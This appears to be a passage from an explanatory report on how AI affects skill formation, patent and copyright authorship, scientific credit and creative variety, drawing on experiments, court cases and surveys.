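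The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed to review machine-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

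They also watched recordings of how the AI group worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
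| Began with questions, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find errors or check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. The assistant was an older model, GPT-4o, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use an agent, because they don't have to think about what to ask.

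Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of AI help in a school experiment, which Yao (2026) summarises in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those who could use ordinary ChatGPT got grades 48 percent higher on mathematics practice but 17 percent lower in an exam taken without it. Pupils who had an AI tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades did not suffer in the same way.

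People don't always learn less when they use AI at work. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, described by Yao, senior lawyers who had used AI did better on a later task without it than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did either well or badly, which suggests that some had learned from the AI and others had let it do the work. In a call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant worked faster when it broke down than they had before it was introduced.

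There seems to be no comparable study of engineers who learned with computer-aided design (CAD), although firms have used it for decades. Such a study would be only a partial guide, because a CAD program takes over the drawing, while a design agent may also choose the shape and decide which simulations to run.

### A field that cannot manage alone

A whole profession could lose a skill without anyone noticing, though no experiment can show such a loss. Suppose 900 engineers can design a certain kind of circuit unaided, each works for 30 years, and 30 retire every year. If beginners stop learning the skill today, 600 engineers will still have it in ten years, all with at least ten years' experience, so their employers might see no problem, or even an improvement. Twenty years after that, the last of them will have retired, leaving nobody to teach it.

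Beginners may stop learning because experts no longer need their help. Yao cites Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery, where the expert controls the operation from a console and needs less help from trainees. Some trainees had to find their own ways to learn. Beane told Communications of the ACM that AI makes senior engineers and programmers faster but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with senior colleagues.

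Interviews with junior programmers suggest something similar is happening in software. In 12 of the 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), the juniors said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still asked about the project's conventions, the business rules and the overall structure. Those conversations are arguably more valuable, but most of the juniors felt they were learning less deeply.

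Employers and governments have little data that would show whether people are losing these skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale of current AI use. The paper does not conclude that skills are already declining at that scale.

Fields can lose a skill even without AI. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons programme needed Fogbank, a classified material that it had last made in the 1980s. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. They discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that the new process removed,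 and that the original workers had not known about this dependence.

### Skills that nobody missed

Losing most other skills does far less damage. Engineers gave up slide rules and long multiplication, and few people would want them back. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the limited evidence that AI weakens people's skills with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

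The comparison with hand calculation is fair if other people keep the skill, as the programmers of statistical software did when researchers stopped doing the sums themselves. But if most firms relied on the same few AI models, those firms might all lose a skill at about the same time.

The comparison also holds if the tool's failure does little harm. Anyone with a broken calculator can pick up another one and get the same answer. Bainbridge similarly argues that if shutting down an industrial plant is simple and cheap, it can shut itself down, and nobody needs the skill to rescue it. An aircraft in flight can't simply be shut down. A company whose agent gets stuck on a phone case can wait for a better model, but an airline with a grounded fleet needs someone who can find the software fault right away.

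Calculators left people to decide what to calculate and to notice absurd answers. An engineer who has forgotten long division still knows that a bracket can't weigh as much as the engine. AI agents increasingly decide what to calculate as well, and people who rely on them may get less practice at spotting errors.

If AI systems keep improving, people may rarely have to finish designs that AI cannot. They would still need to judge whether to accept the AI's designs, and licensed engineers in North Carolina would still need to be able to reproduce the results without AI.

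### Training, examination and practice

The fading of a skill is the easiest kind of loss to repair, at least in principle. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends bringing back the practice that AI displaced. It also considers this kind of loss the easiest to detect, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. Detecting it this way requires continuing to test people without AI.

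Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators and do some flying by hand, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. Designers could practise with less risk, because a mistake in a CAD file doesn't injure anyone. An engineer might design one part a month unaided and then compare it with the agent's version.

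Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as set responses. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The owners of these systems, however, have the least obvious reason to pay for that training.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that junior researchers do the skill-building parts of their work without AI until they are competent. Senior colleagues would judge when they are competent, rather than count repetitions. This is a sensible default but probably stricter than necessary, because some people learned well by asking an AI for explanations.

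Working without AI is also hard to enforce. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a clearer warning. The participants were paid online workers. Apprentices who want to learn a trade may behave better, but they would have to resist using AI for years.

Heidari and Mohseni therefore want strict rules only where a supervisor can see the work. Elsewhere they would test what students can do by having them defend their methods orally, perform analyses live and critique unfamiliar work. An engineering firm could ask a trainee to explain why an arm of a bracket is thick and what would happen if it were thinner. It would not matter whether the trainee had learned this from a colleague or an AI.

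Data from programming contests give this idea some support. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site, and looked for habits typical of AI help, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users with no link to two major supervised contests that ban AI, those with more of these habits improved slightly less. The difference was about 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who had reached those contests, those with more of these habits showed no clear slowdown. Yao could not see who had used AI, and thinks the qualifying rounds mostly filter out people who let it replace their practice. An exam that works this way would protect the public from unskilled engineers, but would not by itself improve anyone's skills.

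Someone also has to teach these skills. Heidari and Mohseni observe that senior researchers now gain more by working with AI than by training students, and they want universities to count mentoring in hiring and promotion. They would measure it by what former students go on to do rather than by papers written jointly with students, which are easy to multiply with AI.

An exam at the start of a career does not keep skills from fading later. Airline pilots have to keep showing that they can fly, whereas most US states let professional engineers renew their licences by taking courses. A licensing board could add an hour to those courses in which engineers, unaided, look for faults planted in drawings.

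## Who counts as the inventor or author

An engineer can judge a design well, seal it and answer for it without having invented it. Nobody had to separate these roles when M Arie Kurniawan won GE's 2013 bracket contest, because he thought of the bracket, drew it and could explain it. Once a machine supplies the idea or the drawing, it matters whether people are crediting someone for inventing the design or for judging it and answering for it.

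Under US patent law, the inventor is whoever thought of the solution. For the bracket, the solution is its shape and how it carries the load. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling the invention, usually until 20 years after the application.

In copyright law, the author is whoever determined the expression, such as the words of a report, the lines of a drawing or the text of a program. Copyright protects Kurniawan's drawings from copying but does not cover how the bracket works.

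Scientific credit depends more on custom than on law. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, expects every author of a paper to have contributed substantially, helped to draft or revise the text, approved the final version and agreed to answer for the work. A researcher who carries out an experiment exactly as someone else planned it may therefore be an author of the paper but not an inventor of the drug it tests.

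### An idea complete enough to build

US courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) quotes the courts' definition of conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experimentation. It must be a specific solution, such as an H-shaped beam with particular arms, holes and thicknesses, rather than just a goal, such as a bracket 30 percent lighter than the old one.

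A patent divides the invention into claims, numbered sentences that each list the features it covers. The inventor must have known every feature in a claim and be able to describe the invention precisely. But US courts have long held that inventors don't have to know why their inventions work. Someone who had drawn one of Sengupta's random-looking radio chips by hand could patent it without knowing what any patch of metal does.

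In July 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether an inventor had to be human by applying for two patents that named DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the only inventor. He maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception. Inventors must submit an oath or declaration, so he supplied a statement on DABUS's behalf. He also supplied a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself.

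The US patent office rejected Stephen Thaler's applications naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in US statutes means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The act also refers to this individual as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". The court did not examine whether DABUS had invented anything, because the patent office had not disputed Thaler's account. It also left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

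South Africa did grant patents that name DABUS. Its patent office checks whether an application is in order, but not whether the invention is new or who conceived it, so the grant is weak evidence of how a South African court would rule. The difference between countries still matters to companies that file abroad, because they usually apply in one country first and then claim that filing date elsewhere. The USPTO does not accept such a claim if the foreign application names an AI system as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the US application must list only the person.

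Few applicants say, as Thaler did, that they contributed nothing. More often, a person and an AI system both contribute. For these cases, USPTO (2024) borrowed the *Pannu* factors, a test named after a 1998 case that courts use for human collaborators. To count as an inventor, a person had to contribute significantly to the invention's conception, make a contribution that was not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what was already well known. Each claim needed at least one person who passed this test.

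In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance entirely. It now applies the *Pannu* factors only when more than one person is involved, reasoning that the factors determine who is a joint inventor and that an AI system cannot be one. It treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a research database. Someone who works alone with an AI system must meet the ordinary definition of conception to count as the inventor.

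The new version is stricter as written, because a person now needs the complete idea rather than a significant share of it, but it is probably more lenient in practice. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on a patent law blog, argue that the law has not changed, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They think a new director is telling examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents.

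The new guidance also does not settle whether the first person to understand a complete design made by AI has conceived it. Suppose an AI system turns a one-line request into a complete design, and an engineer studies it until they can describe every feature. If a colleague had produced the design, the engineer would not be the inventor, because the idea came from the colleague. But the guidance treats AI as a tool, and inventors may take ideas from tools, books and conversations. The 2024 version suggested that the engineer would not have conceived the design. A court will probably have to decide, because the office's guidance does not bind judges.

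### Who determined the expression

Thaler brought a parallel case about copyright. He tried to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025 (Justia, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025).

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at its other provisions on authors. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer requires a signature. The judges conceded that none of these is essential to being an author. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law barred them from owning the copyright. But the judges thought that the act as a whole made sense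 only if authors are human.

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused, without comment, to take it (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The human-authorship rule therefore stands. The Supreme Court could still consider the rule in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), a law firm's commentary.

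Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court did not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office in time. Whether a person can be the author of what they make with AI matters more to most users, and the Copyright Office had already addressed that question in a January 2025 report. According to its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can meet this standard if their own drawing is still visible in the output, or if they arrange the material creatively.

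The Copyright Office's report concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The office illustrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The picture included what the prompt specified, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring, size and pose, and added a human hand that did not belong there. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* adds that the office was not persuaded by arguments that revising a prompt many times changes this conclusion. Because the conclusion depends on the technology, it could change if AI systems follow instructions much more exactly in future.

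The appeals court was more generous, writing that the author of a work made with AI must be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". A commentary from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, objects that the rule will have little practical effect if the user is the author only in name. But the court didn't need its remark about users to decide the case, and it expressly avoided ruling on how much a person must contribute, so what the user determined still matters for registration.

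### Three people with a claim

People at Verkor wrote a 219-word document and received the design of a processor. The document set the pipeline and the target speed, but the AI agent added the fast multiplier. Under the 2024 guidance, someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor of the solution, although a prompt written to draw out a particular solution could count. The guidance cites a 2018 decision about a dog harness. Verhoef had seen the problem of connecting the harness's cord to the dog's toes, but he was not the sole inventor because someone else had proposed how to solve it.

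Verkor's engineers also built the agent. USPTO accepted in 2024 that people who design or train an AI system to elicit a particular solution to a specific problem could be inventors of that solution. Verkor's agent designs chips in general, so this argument seems weak for one multiplier. The company would have a much better claim to have invented the agent. (Whether anything in VerCore is new enough to patent is a separate matter.)

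Copyright might protect the 219 words. The code that describes the circuit is harder to protect, because the agent determined nearly all of it, much as the image generator did with the cat.

The two OpenAI staff members who designed a talking device without editing the files have a better chance of counting as inventors, depending on what they told the model. If one of them wrote "put the speaker behind the screen and let the sound out through this gap", that person conceived the arrangement, whoever drew it, but if they only wrote "make it smaller", the solution came from the model. Editing a file by hand is neither necessary nor sufficient for conception, so "no direct human edits" doesn't settle who invented the device. The same test applies to design patents, which protect a product's appearance, and that could be a problem for OpenAI because the model developed the device's look.

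The hardest case is when someone picks the best of a thousand AI-generated designs. If they sort the designs by weight and strength and take the top one, any competent engineer could have made the same choice. Under the 2024 guidance, merely recognising an AI system's output as an invention did not necessarily make someone an inventor, particularly if the output's usefulness would be apparent to others in the field.

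In some fields nobody can predict whether an idea will work, and courts may then find that conception was complete only when an experiment succeeded. The guidance cites a 2020 case about a cancer treatment. A scientist, Dr Freeman, had used an automated search tool to identify relevant sequences, then showed in the laboratory that several types of tumour produce a certain protein. The court recognised Freeman as a joint inventor. So a chemist who tests a thousand machine-designed molecules and discovers what one of them does may have a real claim to inventorship, while someone who only reads a ranking of them probably does not.

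Choosing one finished picture from a thousand is an equally weak basis for copyright, because the choice doesn't determine what is in the picture. Copyright could protect the creative arrangement of fifty such pictures in a book, but other people could still copy the individual pictures.

### Names on scientific results

Mathematicians have recently had to decide what to do when a machine does a very large share of the work. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while preserving sums and multiples. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The paper proves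 that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, an internal Anthropic model found the argument. The company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

The signature may well be the most accurate description of who found the proof. It also advertises Anthropic's product, which gave the company another reason to use it. But it names no person who has agreed to answer for the paper. That matters little for this result, because readers can rely on the proof checkers instead of anyone's word. It would have mattered much more if Claude had signed the A-Lab's paper on new materials, because when crystallographers objected to that paper, someone had to defend the reading of the X-ray data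 or withdraw it.

Levent Alpöge put his own name on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but was open about how far Claude had outpaced him near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) and credits both of them in the title.

Nobody can patent a theorem, but the legal tests still help to show what Alpöge did. He posed the problem and chose the approach, which would probably make him a joint discoverer if Claude were a human colleague. He would have more trouble showing that he formed the complete idea alone, because the later steps went beyond what he contributed. The journal editors' criteria raise another difficulty, because Alpöge can answer for how he and Claude produced the proof and how others checked it, but on the day of release he had published no explanation of why it works.

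A single name on a paper can't show how people and AI divided the work. The AI-use statements in Heidari and Mohseni's paper itemize that division. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline, the recommendations for each phase of research and the first draft without AI. Claude checked her initial list of 18 papers and added about 120 works, and she verified every citation against its source. Claude also identified four of the main objections that the paper answers. It drafted two of the revisions at her request. Later it drafted several passages from points she supplied, including one on whether AI systems could be members of the scientific community, and she edited them.

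Mohseni's list is shorter. He dictated his arguments to Claude, which recorded and clarified them. He says a review by ChatGPT led him to propose part of the paper's case for human direction, the argument that a society should decide for itself what to pursue. Claude drafted both authors' statements from the session records, and Mohseni says he reviewed and edited his.

A human assistant who had done as much as Claude did could reasonably have asked to be a co-author. Heidari and Mohseni would not give current AI systems that standing because the systems do not answer to professional norms, colleagues cannot penalize them as they would a member of the community, and the systems stake no reputation on their claims. They do not rule out AI co-authors forever, since communities decide who can be a member and have changed their minds before.

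The statements therefore separate who did the work from who is responsible for it. They still depend on authors' honesty, because software can check that every part has been filled in but not that the answers are true. Heidari published a log of her search queries, which readers can check. She and Mohseni also want authors to mark which references they have read and understood and which they have only consulted. A reviewer can test those claims with a few questions.

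### Whether the law should insist on a human name

The usual argument for the rule is that governments grant patents and copyrights to encourage people to create things, and the appeals court in the copyright case observed that machines do not respond to economic incentives. The USPTO added in 2024 that patents on inventions made without human ingenuity could keep people from building on those inventions.

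Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. The people who pay for the computers do respond to incentives. The Federal Circuit called his policy arguments speculative and said that, in any case, they could not override the wording of the law. The arguments are stronger for some products than for others. An AI system may design a promising protein cheaply, but testing it as a medicine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company may not pay for that if rivals can sell copies afterwards. Even without a patent, though, US law protects new biological medicines from copies for 12 years, whoever conceived them. A 20-year monopoly on a phone case that an AI agent designs in an afternoon would mostly raise prices.

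Companies may also keep inventions secret if they can't patent them. As Göpfert and colleagues note, the patent system rewards inventors for disclosing what they have made. A chip company that can't patent a machine-made circuit may be able to hide it inside the chip for years, but a bracket maker can't, because a competitor can buy a bracket and measure it. The public would therefore lose knowledge mainly about products that are hard to take apart or manufacturing processes that outsiders never see.

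Accountability is a good reason to require a human author on a scientific paper but a weak reason to require a human inventor on a patent. If a patented bracket breaks and injures someone, that person can sue the manufacturer, and the inventor named on the patent normally owes nothing. Still, naming a machine as the inventor in an official document might encourage people to blame computers instead of humans or companies, which Göpfert and colleagues list among the threats to accountability.

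The most awkward objection to the rule is that it rewards false claims. Thaler lost because he told the patent office that he had not conceived the inventions. The office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so if he had named himself, it would probably not have questioned him. As AI systems do more of the inventing, more applicants will have a reason to exaggerate their contribution.

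Applicants take a risk by lying about who invented something. A knowingly false declaration is a crime, and a court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventors if the error can't be corrected. A rival accused of infringement has a motive to look for evidence. Grant Steyer, a patent attorney whom Wong interviews in *AI-Driven Design and IP Laws* (2026), advises inventors to save their prompt logs to help prove that they came up with the invention. But the same logs could also be evidence that the AI system supplied every important feature. Most patents never reach a courtroom, so this threat mainly deters people whose patents are valuable enough to litigate.

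Steyer has also met inventors who could not explain parts of their own applications. One had left in a passage that described something physically impossible, because ChatGPT was convincing. A patent examiner could ask inventors to explain each claim, as reviewers ask authors to defend a paper. That would catch applicants who do not understand their claims, but not those who have carefully studied an AI-generated design and say it was their own idea.

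Germany lets applicants be more open about AI's role. In 2024 its Federal Court of Justice held that an inventor must be human but accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Such a note gives the public a more accurate account of how the invention was made without giving the machine any rights. In the US, an applicant who volunteered the same information might give a rival evidence to attack the patent. Heidari and Mohseni see a similar problem in science. They expect researchers to report their use of AI honestly only if principled use carries no stigma.

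## What creative work is left for people, and what it becomes

A patent lists its inventors without describing the work each of them did. One may have drawn the entire design, while another may have typed a request to an AI and picked one of the results.

Creative work can be divided into five parts: posing the problem, generating options, choosing among them, refining the choice and making the thing. Even before AI, one person rarely did all five. In the bracket contest, GE posed the problem, chose the winner and printed it, while Kurniawan came up with the shape and refined it. The table shows who did each part in some recent projects.

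| Part | Design | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | People decided to build OpenAI's talking device; AI worked out what it had to do | People set the workshop's theme; the AI Scientist chose the questions | Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859; Alpöge chose to attack it |
| Generating options | AI designed the device's case and circuit board | AI proposed the ideas and experiments | Alpöge chose the approach; Claude went far beyond it |
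| Choosing | People decided which AI-improved circuits to build into Jalapeño | People picked three papers to submit | A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof |
| Refining | AI sped up VerCore's slow parts | AI; people changed no text or code | Mathematicians simplified the Riemann argument |
| Making | A contract manufacturer built the device's prototypes | The A-Lab's robots mixed and heated the powders | None, beyond writing the proof down |

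AI now does most of the generating in all three fields. It does the least in physical making, where people still do the work or set up the machines. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Keil (2026) expects AI to surpass human hardware designers soon but describes how much work comes after the design. Before a machine can cut a bracket from titanium, a machinist chooses the block, decides how to hold it and plans the cuts. Small deviations add up at assembly, so parts that each match their drawings may still not fit together. The firm has a stake in this view because it invests in manufacturing companies, but OpenAI's device had the same problem with tolerances. If AI designs things faster than factories can build them, companies may need more machinists.

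### Whether people move up to judging

A more popular prediction is that people will leave generating options to machines and move up to judging and choosing among them. Grosser (2025) writes in *The Intelligent Workflow* that "design becomes an act of judgment, not drafting." Grosser, a senior fellow at MIT's Mobility Initiative, spent a year interviewing academics, engineers, founders and executives. In the future they describe, an engineer writes down the loads and limits, AI produces thousands of shapes, and the engineer selects one. The interviews were exploratory and covered how AI may change engineering, so they are better evidence of what these people expect than of how they work now.

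In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray (2025) surveyed software practitioners in 38 countries, who similarly expected AI to redefine their roles rather than replace them, though they were moderately worried about a shrinking job market. Other studies, such as *Controlling Context* (2025), draw on enthusiasts. Its researchers interviewed 17 engineers at a large chip company, selected as heavy users of the company's AI tools, which excluded engineers who had tried the tools and given up.

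The best-known study of such a shift cannot count as evidence. "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a paper posted in November 2024, reported that materials scientists discovered more with AI's help, spent more of their time judging its suggestions and enjoyed their work less. MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Some of the findings may still be true of some laboratory.

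Designers' reports of their own work do not fit the prediction very well. For *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) surveyed 337 designers between August 2025 and February 2026. They divided each designer's most recent project into four phases and asked whether the designer had used AI in each.

| Phase | What designers do in it | Share who used AI |
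|---|---|---|
| Discover | Research the problem | 74% |
| Define | State the problem | 68% |
| Develop | Generate and try out solutions | 53% |
| Deliver | Finish and test the solution | 43% |

The share was highest in the first phase, but it should have been highest in the third if designers were using AI to generate designs and working out the problem themselves. A "yes" could mean very different things, however, because a designer who asks ChatGPT to summarise background reading hands over much less than one who asks it what to design. The survey also used a convenience sample, with 43 percent of the designers in Iran. Designers of physical products used AI less than designers of digital ones, and AI tools for 3D design have improved a lot since the survey, so AI use in the third phase has probably grown.

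*A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) linked only one use of AI, generating prototypes, to a sense of lost creativity or ownership among students at the Politecnico di Milano. The students apparently felt more attached to the object than to the research behind it.

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) warns that choosing also becomes harder as the options multiply. An engineer who spends two minutes on each of 1,000 brackets needs more than 33 hours. In practice, the engineer will let software discard most of them by weight and stress, then look at the few that remain. Software can therefore take over whatever part of choosing people can express in numbers. People keep the rest, such as deciding whether a lamp looks right in a living room or whether a mechanic is likely to lift the engine by a bracket.

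*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with short stories that measured what people contribute if they only comment on AI's work. Chains of contributors planned a story, wrote it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. In some chains people did every job, in others a language model did, and in the rest people did one job and the model did the others. Separate readers rated how creative the stories were.

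The researchers also measured how varied the stories were. They used a program to turn each story into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so they could calculate how similar any two stories were. The variety score is one minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt, so a set of identical stories would score 0.

| What people did | Variety score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
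| Revised the story | 0.40 |
| Planned it | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed it | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

Stories that people reviewed were statistically no more varied than those the model wrote alone. Li and colleagues think this was because the model mostly did not take the reviewers' advice. Reviewers also enjoyed their job less than the people who wrote drafts. Reviewing therefore looks like a poor substitute for writing, though the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is old, and a newer one might follow comments better. These reviewers could also only advise, while an engineer who can refuse a design has much more influence.

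Having people do the planning worked better. Readers rated the stories that people had planned about as highly as the all-AI stories, and much of the variety that the planning added survived the later AI stages. People who want to shape what AI produces may therefore do better to work at the start than at the end. The start is also where the designers in the survey used AI most.

Some people do seem to move up to harder creative work when AI takes over routine tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes a study in which AI did the repetitive early work and left employees free for harder creative problems, but the benefit depended on how skilled they were. The prediction that people will move up is probably most accurate for experienced engineers, who learned to judge designs by making many of their own.

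### The hobby site that closed

In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a website for people who rebuild the source code of old video games, announced that the site was closing. Decompiling a game means turning the finished program back into code that a programmer can read and change. In matching decompilation, the strictest kind, the new code must produce exactly the same program as the original. The administrator, who goes by Encounter, said that a matching decompilation of a moderately sized game used to take several active volunteers years (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

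The website decomp.dev, which opened in 2024, listed game decompilation projects and showed how much of each game volunteers had finished, with progress bars meant to keep them motivated, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Encounter accepts that AI can speed up the work considerably if people guide it and review the code. But some people took the volunteers' unfinished code, had AI complete it and raced to release a barely working version of the game. Others ran AI just to push the progress bars up. Encounter called the result "a hollow numbers game" and wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

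The volunteers had very little higher-level work to move up to, because the original game determines both the problem and the answer, and a computer can compare the two programs. Someone still has to decide whether the code is pleasant to read, but that is a small part of what used to be years of work.

Many archivists and speedrunners gained from the change because they now get old code sooner. Archivists want to preserve it, and speedrunners search it for glitches that help them finish games as fast as possible. The volunteers who had enjoyed the work and the company lost something. This is one administrator's account, and only a public index closed, so anyone can still decompile a game by hand. But the case shows the loss of the work separately from the loss of a job, because the volunteers had done it for fun.

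### Better one by one, more alike together

Variety matters in engineering as well as in fiction. If vibration had cracked every flat plate in GE's contest, GE could have used a good arch design instead. If a thousand companies all built the shape that the same AI usually proposes, they would have no other design ready if it failed.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8 percent higher for novelty than those by people working alone, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which roughly meant how publishable they were. The least inventive writers gained the most, while the most inventive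 hardly gained at all.

But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike. The increase was about a tenth of the whole range of similarity that Doshi and Hauser found among stories by people working alone. They compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

Later work suggests that how much AI reduces variety depends on which part of the job it does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors in English. When AI suggested the metaphor, the results became more alike. When people thought of their own metaphor and AI only helped explain it, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, although the explanations drifted towards a common style.

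Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the participants with three language models. They gave the models each real participant's background, such as age, education and first language, and asked them to write as that person. The best model produced about three quarters of the variety of people working without AI. Increasing the randomness helped only up to a point, and at the highest setting about one word in seven from one model was gibberish. Newer models may do better. For now, individual writers have a good reason to use AI suggestions even though they reduce variety, because AI-suggested metaphors generally got higher ratings.

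Scientists may face the same conflict. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural science papers for signs of AI use. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project more than a year earlier.

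To compare the range of topics, the researchers placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's average position to its most remote paper. This distance was typically 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Because this distance depends on a single remote paper, Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly the papers were spread, and AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

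The study compares two kinds of paper, so it does not show that any field has shrunk. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and a field that includes them may still cover more topics every year. Scientists also seem to have used AI mainly where data were plentiful, which could explain the narrower range even if AI changed nobody's choice of topic. Most of the AI in the study was older software that finds patterns in data rather than agents that propose hypotheses. The worry about the future is still reasonable. If using AI helps a scientist's career and AI works best with plenty of data, fewer scientists will study questions for which data are scarce, such as how a natural phenomenon first arose.

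Go provides evidence on the other side. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and stronger programs soon followed. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals played better and made more moves that nobody had recorded before. These new moves also tended to be better than earlier new moves.

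Unlike the story writers, Go players study with an AI program but play without one. At home they can try a strange move and find out at once whether it is good, and in a match they gain by surprising an opponent. The writers put AI's idea straight into the finished story and gained nothing by differing from one another.

The Go study measured novelty, meaning whether a move differs from those in past games. Variety is whether the items in a set, such as a group of stories, differ from each other. If every professional adopted the same new opening, novelty would rise at first but variety would fall. The study is therefore weak evidence against homogenisation, but good evidence that people can become more inventive by learning from a machine that outperforms them. An engineer could try something similar by designing a bracket alone and then asking AI to find its weaknesses.

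### Making by hand when a machine does it better

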